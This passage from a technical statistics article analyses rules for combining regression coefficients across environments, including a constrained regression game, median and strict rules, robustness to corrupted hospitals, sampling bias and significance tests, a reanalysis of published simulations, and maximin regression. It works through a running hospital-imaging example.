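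The assumption about the noise is essential. In the oxygen example, the noise in the outcome is what changes. If cloudiness has the same variance in both hospitals, the equations reduce to $3.96\,w_2 = 3.96$, so the weight on the oxygen dose is 1 and the weight on cloudiness is undetermined. The game, by contrast, ends close to the ideal predictor.

In later theoretical work, Fan and colleagues take a different approach from the game. They study systems of linear equations in which the equations for the predictors can change between environments, and look for a set of predictors whose relation to the outcome stays the same. Because they evaluate the whole set at once, there is no need to interpret a coefficient on cloudiness that depends on whether the oxygen dose is also in the model.

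## More than two environments

In an appendix, Ahuja and colleagues extend the constrained regression game to any number of environments. They again assume that any predictor whose coefficient differs between environments is uncorrelated with all the others, so the game still splits into a separate game for each of these predictors.

An equilibrium still exists, but the conservative rule no longer applies to the full set of coefficients. With an odd number of environments, the equilibrium coefficient is the median of the environment coefficients. With an even number, it is the result of applying the conservative rule to only the two middle coefficients.

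### Opposing analysts cancel in pairs

Suppose the coefficients on scanner marks in five hospitals are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −0.5 and −0.9, and the bound is 5. The table shows the analysts' choices at equilibrium and how they change when a sixth hospital joins.

| Hospital | Coefficient | Choice with five hospitals | Choice with six hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 |
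| D | −0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| E | −0.9 | −5 | −5 |
| F | −0.2 | | −5 |
| Sum | | 0.6 | 0 |

With five hospitals, analysts A and B want a larger sum and choose the upper bound, while D and E want a smaller one and choose the lower bound. These four choices cancel, so C can set the sum to exactly 0.6. No other sum is possible. If the sum were above 0.6, C, D and E would all choose −5. A and B can add at most 10, so the sum would be −5 or less, a contradiction. The same argument in reverse rules out a sum below 0.6.

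With hospital F, there are six analysts. The outer four still cancel, so C and F play the two-hospital game. Their coefficients have opposite signs, so the sum is zero. If hospital F had a coefficient of 0.3 instead, the sum would be 0.3, with F at −4.7 and C at 5.

The median formula of Renault and Trannoy for average voting explains why odd and even numbers of analysts differ. The formula includes one fewer fixed number than there are voters. In the regression game, the fixed numbers are the possible sums when every analyst is at a bound but not all are at the same one. For five analysts with a bound of 5, these sums are −15, −5, 5 and 15. Two are at or below every coefficient and two are at or above every coefficient, so they do not affect the median. For six analysts, the sums are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the 0 affects the median.

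The preference for zero therefore disappears when the number of hospitals is odd, and a spurious predictor gets a weight of zero only if its median coefficient is exactly zero. With two hospitals whose coefficients are 0.5 and −0.25, the scanner marks get a weight of zero. Adding a third hospital with a coefficient of 0.3 changes that weight to 0.3.

With an even number of hospitals and no coefficient exactly zero, a predictor is excluded only if it has as many positive coefficients as negative ones. If each sign is random, the probability of an equal split falls from 1/2 with two hospitals to 3/8 with four and about 1/4 with ten.

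### The strict rule

A more direct way to extend the conservative rule to many environments is to return zero if any two coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise keep the one with the smallest magnitude. This strict rule returns the point nearest zero in the interval from the smallest coefficient to the largest. For the five hospitals in the table, it gives 0, while the median gives 0.6.

Under the strict rule, adding hospitals makes exclusion more likely, because each one is another chance for a sign to differ. For five spurious predictors with random signs, the probability of excluding all five rises from 1 in 32 with two hospitals to 72% with five and 99% with ten.

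Economists study the same formula under the name "target rule". *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) considers a group that must choose a number from an interval, where some members may not care about the result. A target rule returns a fixed target if it lies between the lowest and highest preferred values, and otherwise returns the preferred value nearest to it. The strict rule is the target rule with a target of zero.

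De and colleagues proved that, with three or more members, only target rules can produce every number in the interval and also prevent any one or two members from manipulating the result by misreporting. The rules include a default value for when no member has a stake in the result. Two members together can manipulate the median. Suppose three hospitals report 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a fourth has no stake in the result. If the fourth abstains, the median is 0.5. If it reports 0.1 to help the first hospital, the middle pair becomes 0.2 and 0.5, and the result drops to 0.2. Under the strict rule the result is already 0.2, and no report from the fourth hospital can help the hospitals that want a higher one.

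### The guarantee over pooled regression

Ahuja and colleagues state that the same proof techniques extend their guarantee over pooled regression to more than two environments. They do not.

Suppose three hospitals have equal shares of data, equal variances, and coefficients of 0.6, 0.7 and −2 on scanner marks. This case meets all the conditions of the theorem. It arises in the model with one confounder if frailty affects the marks with strength 1, the noise in the marks has variance 1, and the effects of frailty on the grade are 1.2, 1.4 and −4. The game gives the median, 0.6. The pooled coefficient is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 2)/3 \approx -0.23$, much closer to the ideal value of zero.

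The pooled coefficient still lies in the interval spanned by the hospitals' coefficients, which now runs from −2 to 0.7. But the game's coefficient is no longer the point in that interval nearest zero, which the argument for two hospitals requires it to be. The published version of the proof fails at the step that sets the game's coefficient to zero whenever the signs differ.

The guarantee can fail even when all the coefficients have the same sign. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the median is 0.6 and the pooled coefficient is 0.47. The guarantee can also fail with an even number of hospitals. Coefficients of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and −2 give 0.6 in the game and 0.025 with pooling.

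Suppose the coefficients in three hospitals are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, and the hospitals have equal shares of the data and equal predictor variances. The average squared distance from zero is then 0.45 times the distribution's variance for the median, 0.33 times for pooled regression and 0.05 times for the strict rule. The median does better than pooling when one extreme coefficient pulls the average away from zero, as with coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 3, which have a median of 0.2 and an average of 1.1.

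The strict rule keeps the guarantee for any number of environments, because it always takes the point of the interval nearest zero.

### Corrupted environments

The guarantee assumes that stable predictors have the same coefficient in every hospital. Suppose one of five hospitals attaches the grades to the wrong patients. All its coefficients are then zero, so the strict rule returns zero for every predictor. If the true coefficient on cloudiness is 2, the median still gives 2 and pooled regression with equal shares and variances gives 1.6, so the strict rule's estimate of 0 is the worst of the three.

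The median withstands any minority of bad hospitals in this example, and a more general theorem exists. *Byzantine* is the term in computer science for participants that may send arbitrary values. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for the median of $n$ inputs, of which $f$ are Byzantine. The squared distance between the median and the average of the honest inputs is at most

$$4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$$

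times the variance of the honest inputs. For five hospitals this factor is about 7 with one bad hospital and 36 with two. No method can have a guarantee of this kind unless the bad inputs are a minority.

A stable predictor has the same coefficient in every honest hospital, so the variance of those coefficients is zero and the median recovers the shared value exactly. The theorem is less useful for a spurious predictor, because it guarantees only a result near the honest hospitals' average, which is biased in the same way as pooled regression.

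The bound also depends on how one measures the error. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) measures it with distances instead of squared distances. Its guarantee for a median taken coefficient by coefficient weakens with the square root of the number of coefficients, so it is ten times weaker for 100 predictors than for one.

The median ignores a minority whether its data are accurate or corrupt. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives an example from distributed training, where many computers each propose a change to a shared model. If half the data belong to one class, a quarter to another and so on, the median proposal always comes from the two largest classes. The model never learns the other classes, even though no computer is faulty. In the hospital example, D and E are a minority with accurate data. Their data show that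 the relation between scanner marks and grades can reverse, but the median weight is still 0.6.

### Tolerating a few dissenting environments

The median and the strict rule are the two extremes of one family of rules. Each rule in the family discards the $t$ largest and the $t$ smallest coefficients for each predictor and applies the strict rule to the rest. With $t = 0$, this is the strict rule itself. The largest possible $t$ leaves one coefficient if the number of hospitals is odd and two if it is even, and applying the strict rule to what remains gives exactly the result of the game.

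Equivalently, the rule for $r$ hospitals takes the median of their coefficients and $r - 1 - 2t$ zeros. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes the general form of such rules, which take the median of the voters' values and a set of fixed values called "phantom voters".

If at most $t$ hospitals are corrupt, every coefficient that remains after the discarding lies within the range of those from the uncorrupted hospitals, so a stable predictor keeps its correct weight. However, a spurious predictor also remains if its coefficients differ from the rest in at most $t$ hospitals. The guarantee over pooled regression no longer holds once $t \ge 1$.

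| Predictor | Coefficients in five hospitals | Ideal | Pooled | Strict rule | $t=1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −0.5, −0.9 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Spurious | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, −0.9 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Stable, one bad hospital | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable, two bad hospitals | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

No value of $t$ gives the ideal coefficient in every row. In both the second and third rows, four hospitals agree and one differs, so a rule that allows the exception in one row also allows it in the other. Choosing $t$ therefore means guessing whether a single hospital that differs is more likely to have bad data or to reveal a spurious relation. Some methods for training neural networks set a similar threshold for agreement between the signs of gradients.

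The two rows do differ in that the four agreeing hospitals have identical coefficients only when the predictor is stable. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Inference for Federated Meta-Learning*, use this kind of information. They assume that more than half the sites share the same model and let the others differ in any way. Their method tests whether each pair of sites has the same model, and in its simplest form it selects the sites that match more than half of the total. They used it to study the risk of death among COVID-19 patients, with records from 16 healthcare centers that represent 275 hospitals in four countries.

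Guo and colleagues also found in simulations that confidence intervals based on the median contained the true value too rarely. Their own intervals account for mistakes in selecting the sites. But the majority's model can still include spurious predictors. If most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes at the same rate, the majority's coefficient on the tube is spurious.

Setting a small bound in the game is another compromise. With a bound of 0.4, five analysts who agree on a coefficient of 2 can just reach it with their sum. For the coefficients in the first row, three analysts end at 0.4 and two at −0.4, so the sum is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Choosing a bound this small requires knowing roughly how large the stable coefficients are, and predictors measured in different units would need different bounds.

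### How the data are divided into environments

A hospital could count as one environment, or each of its wards or years could count separately. Pooled regression gives the same result either way, as long as the intercepts stay the same, but the median of the coefficients can change. For example, if hospital E, with a coefficient of −0.9, divides its data into equal parts that all have that coefficient, the median counts −0.9 once for each part.

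| Parts of hospital E | Number of environments | Median or middle-pair rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.5 | 0 |

The data are the same in every row, but the game's coefficient goes from positive to negative. Something similar happens if hospitals A, B and C belong to one network that trains all its radiologists together. They are then closer to one source of evidence than to three, but they still count as three and outweigh hospitals D and E.

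Such copies do not affect the strict rule, because they do not change the range of the coefficients. If the parts have different coefficients, the hospital's overall coefficient is a weighted average of theirs, so dividing the hospital can only widen the range and move the result toward zero. With unlimited data, this does not harm stable predictors, but in small parts noise can produce false conflicts of sign.

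Merging environments can hide a conflict between their coefficients. With coefficients of 0.5, −0.25 and 0.3 from three hospitals, the strict rule returns zero. If an analyst merges equal amounts of data from the first two hospitals before applying the rule, their joint coefficient is 0.125, and the rule returns 0.125 instead of zero.

Making each analyst's bound proportional to their hospital's amount of data can protect the game from arbitrary divisions. Renault and Trannoy proved that shifting weight between voters on the same side of the outcome leaves the outcome unchanged. If hospital E splits in two, each half gets half the bound, and the result stays at 0.6. But if one hospital had more than half of all the data and the bounds were wide enough, its analyst could move the result to that hospital's own coefficient whatever the other analysts chose. With two hospitals of unequal size,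 the game would then return the larger one's regression.

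## Sampling noise and the published simulations

The guarantees and counterexamples so far assume that each environment's coefficients are computed from unlimited data. A real hospital has a limited number of patients, so its regression only estimates each coefficient. The standard error (SE) measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample of patients to another. Halving it takes about four times as many patients.

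Noise makes an average less precise but does not bias it. The conservative rule keeps the smaller of two estimates, so it tends to pick the one that noise has pushed toward zero.

### How far the smaller estimate falls short

Suppose a stable predictor has a true coefficient $\beta$ in both hospitals. The estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are independent and normally distributed around $\beta$ with the same standard error, and $\beta$ is large enough that both are almost certainly positive. The rule then returns the smaller one, which is the average minus half the gap:

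$$\min(\hat a, \hat b) = \frac{\hat a + \hat b}{2} - \frac{|\hat a - \hat b|}{2}$$

The average is correct on average, so the whole bias comes from the gap. The difference $\hat a - \hat b$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\mathrm{SE}$. The mean absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(\hat a, \hat b)] = \beta - \tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt2\,\mathrm{SE} = \beta - \frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\sqrt\pi} \approx \beta - 0.56\,\mathrm{SE}$$

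If the true coefficient $\beta$ on cloudiness is 2 and the standard error (SE) is 0.1, the rule gives 1.94 on average. The shortfall is slightly smaller for coefficients near zero (0.51 SE when $\beta$ is 1.5 SE), because the rule returns zero instead of a negative minimum.

For stable predictors, the rule is also less accurate than averaging. The smaller of the two estimates has a mean squared error of exactly $\mathrm{SE}^2$, the same as an estimate from one hospital alone, while the average of the two has half that error.

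The bias is worse when the hospitals differ in size. With standard errors $\mathrm{SE}_A$ and $\mathrm{SE}_B$, the shortfall is $\sqrt{(\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2)/(2\pi)}$. If hospital B is so small that its standard error is three times hospital A's, the shortfall is 1.26 times $\mathrm{SE}_A$, and an analyst would estimate the stable coefficients better from hospital A alone. *Analysis and Optimal Targets Setup of a Multihead Weighing Machine* (2015) gives a formula for any number of normal variables, with any means, variances and correlations.

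More hospitals also increase the bias under the strict rule, which takes the smallest magnitude across all hospitals. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), a paper on bias in reinforcement learning, states more generally that the expected minimum of independent estimates with the same distribution is never above their mean, and that adding another estimate never raises this expected minimum. For ten normal estimates, it is about 1.54 SE below the mean.

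### Stable predictors set to zero

If a stable coefficient is small compared with its standard error, noise can give the two estimates opposite signs, and the rule then drops a predictor that it should keep. Suppose the true coefficient is 1.5 standard errors above zero. Each estimate is positive with probability $\Phi(1.5) = 0.933$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The signs conflict with probability

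$$2 \times 0.933 \times 0.067 \approx 0.12$$

With ten hospitals, the strict rule keeps the predictor only if all ten estimates have the same sign. The probability of that is $0.933^{10} \approx 0.50$ (ten negative estimates are almost impossible), so the rule drops the predictor about half the time.

| True coefficient, in standard errors | Two hospitals | Five hospitals, strict rule | Ten hospitals, strict rule |
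|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The 50% figure is worse than it may seem, because a coefficient of 1.5 standard errors in each of ten equal hospitals is about 4.7 standard errors in the pooled data, which would leave almost no doubt about its sign. The game with ten hospitals wrongly returns zero only if exactly five estimates are positive and five are negative, which has a probability of about 0.02% here.

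### Testing whether a sign conflict is real

One remedy is to set a coefficient to zero only if the conflict is statistically significant. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment seems to help one group of patients and harm another, a pattern they call a qualitative interaction. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes Gail and Simon's test for such an interaction between men and women. The test's null hypothesis is that the treatment effect has the same sign in both groups.

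For two hospitals and a 5% error rate, the test requires estimates with opposite signs, each more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. The threshold comes from the worst case, in which one coefficient is far above zero and the other is exactly zero. A false alarm then occurs if the second estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below zero, which has a 5% probability.

If a stable coefficient were 1.5 standard errors in size, an analyst using this test would drop it less than 0.1% of the time, instead of 12%. But if a spurious predictor had true coefficients of 1.5 and −1.5 standard errors, the analyst would detect the conflict only 20% of the time, while the conservative rule would set the coefficient to zero 88% of the time. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the common tests for qualitative interaction as biased and not very powerful.

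An analyst can also require evidence that coefficients agree in sign before keeping a predictor. *Directional replicability* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that fewer than $r$ of $n$ studies have effects of the same sign, so rejecting it supports the claim that at least $r$ do. With two hospitals, $r = 2$ and a 5% error rate, both estimates must have the same sign and be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. A stable coefficient of 1.5 standard errors passes only 20% of the time, and one of 3 standard errors passes 83%. This suits an analyst who would rather lose a stable predictor than keep a spurious one. The test does not exclude spurious predictors whose coefficients have the same sign in both hospitals. With enough data, scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2 also pass.

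With more hospitals, choosing $r$ below $n$ allows a few to differ from the rest, much like discarding the $t$ largest and smallest coefficients, but the test also accounts for the noise in each sign. *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019) warns that counting the estimated effects in each direction is not a valid way to infer how many true effects point that way. The strict rule relies on such estimated signs.

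*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with the probability, given the data and a statistical model, that at least $k$ study effects and the general effect behind them exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$. With a positive threshold, coefficients too close to zero to matter don't count as agreement.

Another option is to test the difference between the coefficients instead of their signs. The analyst averages the two estimates unless a 95% confidence interval for their difference excludes zero, in which case the analyst applies the conservative rule. A stable predictor then gets the more precise average 95% of the time, but small differences often go undetected. When the true coefficients differ by 2.8 times the standard error of each estimate, the test detects the difference only half the time. For scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, each standard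 error would have to be about 0.11 or less to reach even that rate. With larger standard errors, the analyst will usually keep the average, as in pooled regression.

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* argues that the tests commonly used to combine studies do not address whether all the effects lie in the same direction. Better tests of direction would also help when combining regression coefficients across environments.

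### The simulations with ten predictors

Ahuja and colleagues tested the constrained game on simulated data with five stable predictors, each with a true coefficient of 1, and five spurious ones. They used two environments and ran ten trials at each of six sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. They scored each model by its squared distance from the ideal predictor, so a model with all its coefficients at zero scores 5 and a perfect one scores 0.

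The simulations cover four settings, and the spurious predictors are anti-causal in all of them. In two settings, the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other, while the noise in the spurious predictors has a standard deviation of 1 in both. In the other two, the noise in the spurious predictors varies from 0.2 to 2 and the noise in the outcome stays at 1. Each pair includes one setting with confounders and one without.

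They compared the game with pooled regression, IRM and ICP. The table gives the mean squared distances with 1,000 samples.

| What varies | Confounders | Game | IRM | Pooled | ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | No | 0.03 | 3.04 | 4.51 | 5.00 |
| Outcome noise | Yes | 0.05 | 2.88 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| Predictor noise | No | 0.43 | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.002 |
| Predictor noise | Yes | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 2.50 |

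When the outcome noise varies, the game almost recovers the ideal predictor, while the other methods are far from it. ICP scores 5.00 because it accepts no predictors. When the predictor noise varies and there are no confounders, ICP is nearly perfect, and the game's lead over IRM is smaller than the variation in IRM's results between trials.

IRM may also have been at a disadvantage. The original procedure for choosing its penalty strength needs data from a separate validation environment. Ahuja and colleagues had only two environments, so they instead held out a fifth of the data from each.

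### Why the game did so well

Most of these results follow from the example with cloudiness and oxygen dose. Ahuja and colleagues describe a design in which every spurious predictor is an effect of the whole outcome, with a random strength. Their numbers fit a simpler design much better, one that adds together the outcomes of five independent copies of the oxygen example, each with a strength of 1.

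In one copy, the environment coefficients are $1-k_e$ on the stable predictor and $k_e$ on the anti-causal one, where

$$k_e = \frac{\text{variance of the outcome noise}}{\text{variance of the outcome noise} + \text{variance of the predictor noise}}$$

The squared distance from $(1, 0)$ is $2k_e^2$, so for five copies it is $10k_e^2$. Pooled regression has the same form, with each variance averaged over the environments. The game ends at the smaller of the two values of $k_e$, as before.

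When the outcome noise varies, the variances are the same as in the oxygen example, so $k$ is about 0.67 for pooled regression and 0.04 for the game. The squared distances are 4.47 and about 0.01, respectively. When the predictor noise varies, pooled regression has $k = 1/3.02 \approx 0.33$ and the game has $k = 1/5 = 0.2$.

| Squared distance from the ideal predictor | Outcome noise varies | Predictor noise varies |
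|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, calculated | 4.47 | 1.10 |
| Pooled regression, simulated | 4.51 | 1.12 |
| Game, calculated | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Game, simulated | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Conservative rule, calculated | 3.21 | 4.82 |

The simulated values are for 1,000 samples without confounders. If the whole outcome affected each spurious predictor with a strength of 1, pooled regression would score about 2.6 when the predictor noise varies, far above the published 1.12. Random strengths would also make the score vary widely between trials, but the score's standard deviation was only 0.03.

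The game's near-perfect score therefore depends on one environment having almost no outcome noise. When the predictor noise varies, the anti-causal predictors have a weight of 0.2 even in the better environment. The resulting distance of 0.40 would remain even with unlimited data.

The last row of the table shows the result of using the formula instead of playing the game. Applied to the two environments' regressions, the conservative rule would score 3.21 when the outcome noise varies, far worse than the game. When the predictor noise varies, it would score 4.82, more than four times the distance of pooled regression and almost as bad as a model with all its coefficients at zero. The rule again combines small coefficients from different environments, here 0.04 on each stable predictor and 0.2 on each anti-causal one. The simulations are thus evidence for the game with anti-causal predictors,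 but not for the conservative rule.

### Small samples and unfinished training

With 20 samples, the game was the worst of the four methods in every setting. The table shows how its squared distance changed with the sample size in the settings without confounders.

| Samples | Game, outcome noise varies | Pooled, outcome noise varies | Game, predictor noise varies | Pooled, predictor noise varies |
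|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.14 | 4.82 | 7.96 | 2.82 |
| 100 | 4.22 | 4.35 | 7.98 | 1.16 |
| 250 | 3.52 | 4.29 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 4.45 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| 750 | 0.05 | 4.47 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 4.51 | 0.43 | 1.12 |

Sampling noise alone does not explain the results. When the predictor noise varies, five times as much data reduced pooled regression's error from 2.82 to 1.16 but left the game's error at about 8, which is worse than having no model.

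Unfinished training is probably part of the explanation. As in the two-predictor experiment, the analysts took small gradient steps. Each step used a batch of up to 128 samples, and training stopped after 200 passes through the data, so a larger sample also meant more steps. With 20 or 100 samples, one batch held all the data, and training took at most about 200 steps.

The result at 250 samples fits this explanation. The sum leaves the pooled solution only after one analyst reaches the bound. With the step size and bound that Ahuja and colleagues used, this takes roughly 500 turns from a start near zero. A sample of 250 allows about 400 turns, and the game's distance was 1.11, almost the same as pooled regression's 1.12. A sample of 500 allows about 800 turns, and the distance fell to 0.65.

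The table therefore can't show how much data the game needs. To find out, someone would have to train it to convergence at every sample size.

### What nobody has tested

Ahuja and colleagues summarize their experiments as "consistent gains", which is fair for large samples if the comparison is with pooled regression. But their simulations never include the case their theorem covers, in which there are confounders but no anti-causal predictors. In the settings without confounders, the coefficients on the spurious predictors are positive in both environments, so the game never has to resolve a sign conflict.

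The experiments also use no real data and at most two environments. They do not compare the game with the formula, and they measure only the distance from the ideal coefficients, not the prediction error in a third environment.

There seems to be no independent replication. The code is public in IBM's *Out-of-Distribution generalization (OoD)* repository, which became read-only in July 2024. Gupta and colleagues cite the linear game in their work on federated learning, but Ahuja also co-wrote that work.

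The clearest later use of the rule on real data is the explanation method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, again from an overlapping team. Across five datasets of tables, images and text, their method was significantly better than the alternatives in 21 of 40 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Its main advantage was that its explanations were more stable. On small pictures of clothing, its explanations reproduced the model's output much less accurately than a competing method's, with a mean error of 0.100 against 0.001.

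Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method at a large financial institution, on a model that flags fraudulent invoices. Experts there judged that the explanations made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices, especially in the signs of the coefficients. For example, a low score on a country index indicates a high risk of fraud, and the method usually gave that score a negative coefficient, while LIME often gave it a positive one. The researchers report no matching count for LIME, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

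None of this tests prediction in a new environment. The two environments are random resamples of the same altered copies of a case, so their coefficients differ only by sampling noise. If their signs conflict, the coefficient is small compared with its standard error. The false zeros are intended in this application, because the method is used to drop features whose direction the data leave uncertain. Two hospitals also differ in their confounders and equipment, so a sign conflict between their coefficients can come from sampling noise or a real difference.

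## Combining whole coefficient vectors with maximin regression

The conservative rule can combine one predictor's coefficient from hospital A with another's from hospital B, even if each makes sense only alongside the other coefficients from its own regression. Maximin regression mixes the hospitals' complete coefficient vectors instead. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) proposed it in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* for large data sets whose regression coefficients change between sources or over time, to find a single linear model that works reasonably well for every source and period.

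### The worst environment

The explained variance of a coefficient vector $\beta$ in environment $e$ is the variance of the outcome minus the mean squared error of $\beta$. If all variables have mean zero and the predictors have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in every environment, it is

$$V_e(\beta) = \mathbb{E}[Y_e^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y_e - \beta^\top X_e)^2] = 2\beta^\top\Sigma w_e^* - \beta^\top\Sigma\beta$$

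A model that predicts the average grade for every patient has an explained variance of zero, and a model that does worse has a negative explained variance. The maximin effect is the vector $\beta$ that maximizes the smallest explained variance across all environments.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example with two uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1. The coefficient on the first is always 1, and the coefficient on the second, $\eta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives $(1, 1)$, which explains a variance of $2\eta$. This averages 2 but is negative in the 40% of cases where $\eta$ is below zero. The maximin effect is $(1, 0)$, which explains a variance of 1 whatever $\eta$ is.

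### The point of the hull nearest the origin

The convex hull of the environment coefficients is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For two hospitals, it is the line segment between their coefficient vectors. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the maximin effect is the point of the hull $H$ nearest the origin:

$$\beta_{\text{maximin}} = \underset{b \in H}{\arg\min}\ b^\top\Sigma b$$

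$b^\top\Sigma b$ is the variance of the predictions from $b$. When the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it equals the squared length of $b$.

The proof is short. Call the nearest point $m$. Moving from $m$ toward any other point $b$ of the hull cannot bring us closer to the origin, which implies $m^\top\Sigma b \ge m^\top\Sigma m$. If the true coefficients are $b$, then $m$ explains

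$$2m^\top\Sigma b - m^\top\Sigma m \ \ge\ m^\top\Sigma m$$

so $m$ explains at least $m^\top\Sigma m$ in every environment. No other vector can guarantee as much. If the true coefficients were $m$ itself, a vector $\beta$ would explain $m^\top\Sigma m - (\beta-m)^\top\Sigma(\beta-m)$, which is less unless $\beta = m$. Since $m$ is a weighted average of the environments' vectors and explained variance is linear in the true coefficients, $\beta$ must do at least that badly in one of the observed environments.

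With a single predictor, the hull is the interval from the smallest coefficient to the largest. The maximin effect then matches the conservative rule for two environments and the strict rule for more than two. If coefficients have opposite signs, the maximin effect is zero, because any positive weight predicts worse than the average outcome would in the environment with the negative coefficient, and any negative weight does so in the environment with the positive coefficient.

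A coefficient that is the same in every environment stays the same in any weighted average. If there are only confounders and the covariance matrices are equal, so that the hospitals differ only in what affects the grade, the pooled coefficients are also in the hull, and all points of the hull have the same stable part. The maximin effect is the point nearest the origin, so it has the smallest spurious part, measured by the variance that part adds to the predictions. By that measure, it is at least as close to the ideal predictor as pooled regression is. This guarantee holds for any number of environments, unlike the one for the constrained game, and the spurious predictors may be correlated.

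### One set of weights for all predictors

In the hospital example, the coefficient vectors on uncorrelated cloudiness and scanner marks are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. The point nearest the origin on the segment between them is $(1, 0)$, the ideal predictor. If the software instead reports the sum and difference of the two quantities, the segment rotates with the axes and its nearest point still makes the same predictions, but the conservative rule halves the weight on cloudiness.

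With more spurious predictors, maximin regression may not exclude them all, because it has to use the same weights for every coefficient. Suppose there are three uncorrelated predictors with variance 1, and the coefficients are $(1, 0.5, -0.3)$ in hospital A and $(1, -0.1, 0.6)$ in hospital B. Both spurious predictors have conflicting signs, so the conservative rule gives $(1, 0, 0)$. In maximin regression, canceling the second coefficient would require a weight of 0.83 on hospital B, while canceling the third would require 0.33. Maximin regression uses a weight of about 0.49, which gives $(1, 0.21, 0.14)$.

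| Method | Coefficients | Smallest explained variance in A and B | Smallest if each coefficient varies separately | Distance from (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal shares | (1, 0.20, 0.15) | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | (1, 0.21, 0.14) | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Conservative rule | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Maximin regression, by construction, predicts best in the worse of the two observed hospitals, but it is hardly closer to the ideal predictor than pooled regression is.

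### Letting each coefficient vary separately

The fourth column of the table is for a hospital that could have, for instance, hospital B's second coefficient and hospital A's third. If each coefficient can be anywhere between its values in A and B, independently of the others, the possible vectors fill a box with A and B at opposite corners. The segment between A and B is only a diagonal of this box.

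By the same theorem, the best worst-case vector for the box is its point nearest the origin. If the predictors are uncorrelated, $b^\top\Sigma b$ is a sum with one term per predictor, so we can minimize each term separately. The minimizer for each predictor is the point nearest zero in the interval between its two coefficients. The conservative rule is therefore also a maximin effect, but for a larger set of possible hospitals. The rule depends on the choice of columns because the sides of the box are parallel to the axes.

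*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proposes a method that lets the analyst choose the size of such a box. It minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{average squared error over environments}) + \rho\sum_j d_j\,|\beta_j|$$

where $d_j$ measures how much the coefficient from regressing the outcome on predictor $j$ alone varies between environments. The solution is a maximin effect over distributions in which the covariance of each predictor with the outcome differs from its pooled value by at most $\rho d_j$. (The predictors need a pooled variance of 1.)

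At $\rho = 0$ this is pooled regression. For two environments and uncorrelated predictors with variance 1 in both, $d_j$ is half the gap between the coefficients. Setting $\rho = 1$ then gives the box with A and B at its corners, and the solution is the conservative rule. If the predictors are correlated but have the same covariance matrix in both hospitals, $\rho = 1$ gives the penalty that describes the equilibrium of the constrained game, so the equilibrium is also a maximin effect.

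A larger $\rho$ can exclude a predictor even when its coefficients agree in sign, which the rule cannot do. For scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, the solution is $0.35 - 0.15\rho$ until it reaches zero at $\rho \approx 2.3$. The coefficient on cloudiness has no penalty because it does not vary. The method also excludes the dose in the oxygen example, where the dose is an effect of the grade. Regressing the grade on cloudiness alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both hospitals, while regressing it on the dose alone gives 0.51 in one and 0.83 in the other. From $\rho \approx 3.6$ upward, the solution is exactly $(1, 0)$.

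This recovery requires the stable predictors to be uncorrelated with each other in every environment, and the analyst has to choose $\rho$. On real data, sampling noise makes every $d_j$ positive, so a large $\rho$ also shrinks the stable coefficients. This shrinkage is small if the estimates are precise. For example, if the estimated coefficients on cloudiness are 2.03 and 1.98, $\rho = 3$ gives 1.93.

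### Squared error, explained variance and regret

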